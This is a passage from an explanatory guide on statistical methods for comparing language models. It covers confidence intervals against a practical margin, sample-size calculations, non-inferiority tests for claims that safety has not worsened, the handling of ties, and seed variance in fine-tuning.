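- They can weigh the benefit against costs such as retraining or slower answers.

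A pilot study can show which gains are realistic, but not which ones matter.

If a team decides that a gap of less than 4 points between two methods is unimportant, it can compare the confidence interval with both zero and 4.

| 95% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +5 to +9 | A gain that matters |
| +1 to +3 | A real gain, but too small to matter |
| −2 to +2 | No gain that matters |
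| −0.5 to +6.5 | Undecided |

The target also determines how many prompts the team needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% level, Miller's formula for one answer per prompt comes to

N = 7.85 × (variance of d) / δ².

If the verdicts differ on a quarter of the prompts, reliably detecting a 4-point gap takes about 1,230 prompts, a 2-point gap about 4,900, and a 1-point gap about 19,600. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 4.9 points. Cook and colleagues warn against treating the smallest detectable difference as the target, because the size of a benchmark has nothing to do with what users care about.

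### When the claim is that safety has not got worse

Papers sometimes report a higher win rate and add that safety did not change significantly. If the safety test was small, this is weak evidence that safety stayed the same. Suppose two models each answer 200 harmful requests and each complies with 5% of them. The observed difference is zero, but if the two sets of verdicts are independent, its 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 percentage points each way. The new model's true compliance rate could therefore be almost double the old one's.

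Medical researchers who want to show that a treatment is no worse than another run a non-inferiority trial. They fix a margin in advance, which is the largest loss they would accept, and claim non-inferiority only if the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of it. For an alignment paper, the rule would be

upper end of the interval for (new harm rate − old harm rate) < margin.

With a margin of 1 point, the test with 200 requests fails even though the two models did equally well. If both true rates are 5%, about 7,500 requests would give an 80% chance of passing. Fewer are needed if both models get the same requests and tend to fail on the same ones.

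Under the sample protocol given earlier, a method could be called better aligned if the observed rise in each harm was less than 2 points. A non-inferiority test would be stricter, because the upper end of the confidence interval for each rise would have to be below 2 points. With that protocol's 1,000 prompts per harm and harm rates of 5%, the interval extends 1.9 points each way, so a method would pass only if its observed harm rates were about the same as DPO's or lower.

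The choice of margin is an ethical judgement. A 1-point margin allows up to 10,000 extra harmful answers per million harmful requests, which may be tolerable for rude language but not for help with weapons. One of the Swedish trials compared two ways of measuring whether a narrowed artery needs treatment, and used a margin of 3.2 percentage points for death, heart attack or an unplanned procedure within a year. The newer method passed, but the interval for the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these events, ran from 0.79 to 1.58, so a 58% increase was still possible. A reader who thinks the margin was too generous has good reason to reject the conclusion.

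Much of the information in such a test comes from ties. On harmful requests, most pairs of answers will tie because both models refuse. Suppose the new model is safer on 1% of requests, more dangerous on 3%, and tied on 96%. If ties are left out, it loses three times as often as it wins. Across all requests, the net difference is 2 percentage points, which researchers can compare directly with a margin for extra harm. Ajufo and colleagues similarly advise against the win ratio for non-inferiority trials, because ties may mean that the treatments work equally well.

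A test that can't detect harm will make every model look safe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method with two useful checks. It compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and it includes changes known to have an effect, which the test should detect. In a safety test, the second check could use a model trained to comply with harmful requests.

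The training seed also matters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. Researchers who say that a training method does no harm therefore need to test several models trained with it, although a company releasing a single model can test just that one.
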